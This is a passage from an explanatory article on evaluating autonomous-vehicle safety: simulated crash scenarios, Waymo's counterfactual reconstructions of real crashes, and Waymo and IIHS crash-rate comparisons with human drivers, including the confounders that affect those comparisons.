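These results measure how well the software creates crashes, not how safe any vehicle is. Jing and colleagues describe no separate driving system under test, so the traffic model apparently drove the ego vehicle too. Even with a real planner in control, the collision rate would not be a risk, because the altered scenes don't show how often drivers fail to give way like this. If drivers did so in one encounter out of 10,000, and the vehicle crashed in 20% of those cases, the risk would be one crash in 50,000 encounters.

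### Do simulated drivers react like real ones?

A simulated driver can stay close to a recorded path and still react wrongly at a critical moment. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) therefore compares generated crashes with real ones. It divides the lead-up to a crash into three stages: the driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk and makes an emergency response.

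In the real crashes, drivers braked harder as the collision approached. Cars generated by STRIVE and another method, LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating into the conflict with the ego vehicle. The paper's method, CrashSim, reproduced the braking and matched the real proportions of the stages more closely.

CounterScene's added guidance has no term for a driver who notices the danger and brakes, so any such reaction must come from its traffic model, which was trained on nuScenes, where serious conflicts are rare. Coping with drivers who never brake is a hard test for a planner, but it does not show whether the planner's own behaviour gives people enough warning to react.

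### Putting the vehicle into real crashes

While its cars still had test drivers, Waymo began simulating what the car would have done in particular incidents if the driver had not taken over, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes. If the simulated car overlapped with another vehicle's recorded position, its engineers could not automatically count a collision, because the other driver might have reacted.

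Suppose the simulated car brakes to a stop from 15 m/s, with another driver 12 metres behind at the same speed. That driver had no reason to brake in the recording, so in a replay they keep going and hit the car. If a simulated driver instead brakes equally hard after 0.7 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10.5 metres and the cars do not touch. With a delay of one second, the cars collide because the driver would need a gap of at least 15 metres to avoid hitting the car ahead.

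*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company used a model of normal human behaviour to infer how people would react. The results depended heavily on simulation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that 29 of the 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019 happened only in simulation.

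The same group at Waymo had already applied the idea to fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The "initiator" is the road user who made the first unexpected move, and the "responder" is the one who had to react.

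| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because software that stops at red lights will not cause a crash by running one, and police had reported many of the original drivers as impaired. The responder results are better evidence of how the car handles other people's mistakes.

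In these simulations, the researchers aligned the vehicles' paths so that a similar conflict would arise even if Waymo's car had approached differently. This can make the test harder, since a car that kept to the speed limit might have reached the junction later and missed the conflict. The results therefore show how the software handles a conflict, not how often it would meet one.

The simulations also depend on an assumption about what the other driver does next. Repeating the reconstructed path would be realistic for someone who runs a red light without looking, but two drivers heading for the same gap would normally adjust to each other. Scanlon and colleagues produced a single outcome for each simulation and did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance.

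The cases also favour the autonomous vehicle, because they are all crashes that human drivers had. A vehicle could avoid all of them and still cause crashes that human drivers would not, for instance by stopping unexpectedly. Scanlon and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as a complete estimate of safety.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

An impaired driver is a low standard for comparison. In their later paper, published by the engineering society SAE in April 2026, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always looking at the conflict. They used the 16 conflicts from the earlier study in which Waymo's car had to take emergency action, leaving out cases where another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious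 injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, but injury risk was lower with the software than with the model in all 16 cases. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real person is as consistently attentive as the model, so it is a demanding benchmark for emergency reactions.

The benchmark is weaker for judging driving before the emergency, because the model starts with the speed and position of Waymo's car. This isolates the effect of braking and steering but doesn't reveal mistakes made during the approach. Suppose a car passes a hidden crossing at 15 m/s where a careful driver would have slowed to 10 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If someone steps out 12 metres ahead, neither the car nor the model can stop in time. The comparison doesn't include the driver travelling at 10 m/s, whose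 braking distance would be about 7 metres.

Waymo encountered a version of this problem in a larger programme of more than 13,000 simulated scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a software release that braked earlier but had more simulated collisions than the previous release. Compared with the reference model, it had only one additional collision, which involved both the car and the model, because the car's new behaviour had also changed when the model began to react. The release still met Waymo's criteria. Engineers therefore need to compare each release with both the previous release and the model.

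### Crash rates on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. The rates are per million miles and count every crash regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
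| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had 58. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it classifies cases without a report as unknown. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate but still leave it about 90% below the human rate.

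These figures extend a peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries over those miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (95% confidence interval 60–75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.

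The Waymo and IIHS results for injury crashes are close, at 82% and 81%, but their benchmarks for human drivers differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS used a wider area that includes Oakland. The rate for Waymo's own cars is also lower in the IIHS study, because IIHS left out minor incidents.

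### Were the miles comparable?

To treat the difference as an effect of automation, analysts have to estimate how often people would have crashed if they had driven Waymo's miles. Where a car drives is a confounder, since busy streets have more crashes whoever is driving. Waymo adjusts for location by weighting the human rate in each area:

expected human rate = Σ (human crash rate in the area × share of Waymo's miles driven there)

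Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their average rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles in the centre, its rate should be compared with the human rate for that same mix of areas, which is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1.2 would then be 75% lower than the human rate, whereas the unadjusted average would give 57%.

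**Road type.** Both comparisons exclude motorways. IIHS could not adjust for speed limits because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do, lower speeds may explain some of the reduction in injuries.

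**Weather and time of day.** The cities in Waymo's comparison have little snow, so the results don't show how safely its cars drive in it. Neither analysis adjusts for darkness. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Since crash rates are generally higher late at night, a fleet that drives more at night would look worse than it should.

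**Vehicle age.** Many human-driven cars are older and lack modern safety features. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that also compared its cars with newer human-driven vehicles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age seems to explain little of the difference.

Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The next table uses their counts to show how much the comparison depends on that judgement. The human rate is 4.06 crashes per million miles throughout.

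| Waymo crashes included | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported contacts classed as crashes | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those people would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those people would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison, because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that police recorded. The choice between the other two rows is less clear, and Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to Waymo. Waymo's injury figures depend on a different assumption, that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

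In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Automation allows the car to be empty, so occupancy is not a confounder, and adjusting for it would remove part of automation's effect on injuries. But an empty Waymo car does not protect the driver of the other car. The reduction in airbag deployments does not depend on whether the Waymo car was occupied, and it is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

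The human benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating how a robotaxi service changes safety on today's roads, but not for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person.

None of these problems looks large enough to explain an 80% reduction in injury crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would involve about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a one-in-three chance of having none.

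### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest where another driver has to respond to the car ahead. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, compared with a 96% reduction at junctions. These were nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Teoh and colleagues divided two-vehicle rear-end crashes into those in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less often to 3% more often. A car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind, so these crashes do not show that Waymo's cars brake badly. To test whether braking contributed, investigators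 would have to simulate whether the driver behind would also have hit a car that braked as a person would.

The comparison leaves out crashes that a Waymo car causes without contact. Waymo includes a crash only if something made contact with its car, because police records omit human-driven cars that made no contact. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits someone else, the crash is not counted. The same rule applies to human-driven cars, but it excludes crashes caused by the kind of influence on other drivers that causal models are meant to represent. The records do not include fear or stress either.

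Investigators can examine such details in individual crashes. Teoh and colleagues report that in 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Comparing the car with Waymo's attentive-driver model would show whether a person could have braked better from the same speed, but not whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

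In another case they describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Judging the harm the Cruise car did requires separate comparisons for the impact and the dragging, because even if the car could not have avoided the impact, it might have been able to stay where it was afterwards. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in October 2023. Uber's self-driving programme closed after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018.

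### Which part of the vehicle made the difference?

Researchers can estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking by comparing cars that have it with similar cars that do not. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that autonomous vehicles are harder to assess because the software controls the whole driving task. Waymo's low crash rate could come from better sensors, constant attention, obedience to speed limits or good predictions of other drivers. The fleet totals also combine many software releases.

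None of the studies described so far tests the same autonomous vehicle in closed-loop traffic with and without a structural causal model of other drivers. CAR-DESPOT's tests involved no other drivers, and INTERACT predicts reactions with a learned model that has no explicit causal graph. CounterScene's comparisons vary the software that generates the test rather than the vehicle being tested. Scores for finding causal links on highD or answering questions about causes do not measure how safely a vehicle drives.

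Public roads are a poor place to test whether a causal model reduces injury crashes, because the trial would need too many miles. If a model cut Waymo's rate of injury crashes by a further 20%, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles, the company would need to drive about 530 million miles with the model and another 530 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each of those distances is nearly twice the total that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026.
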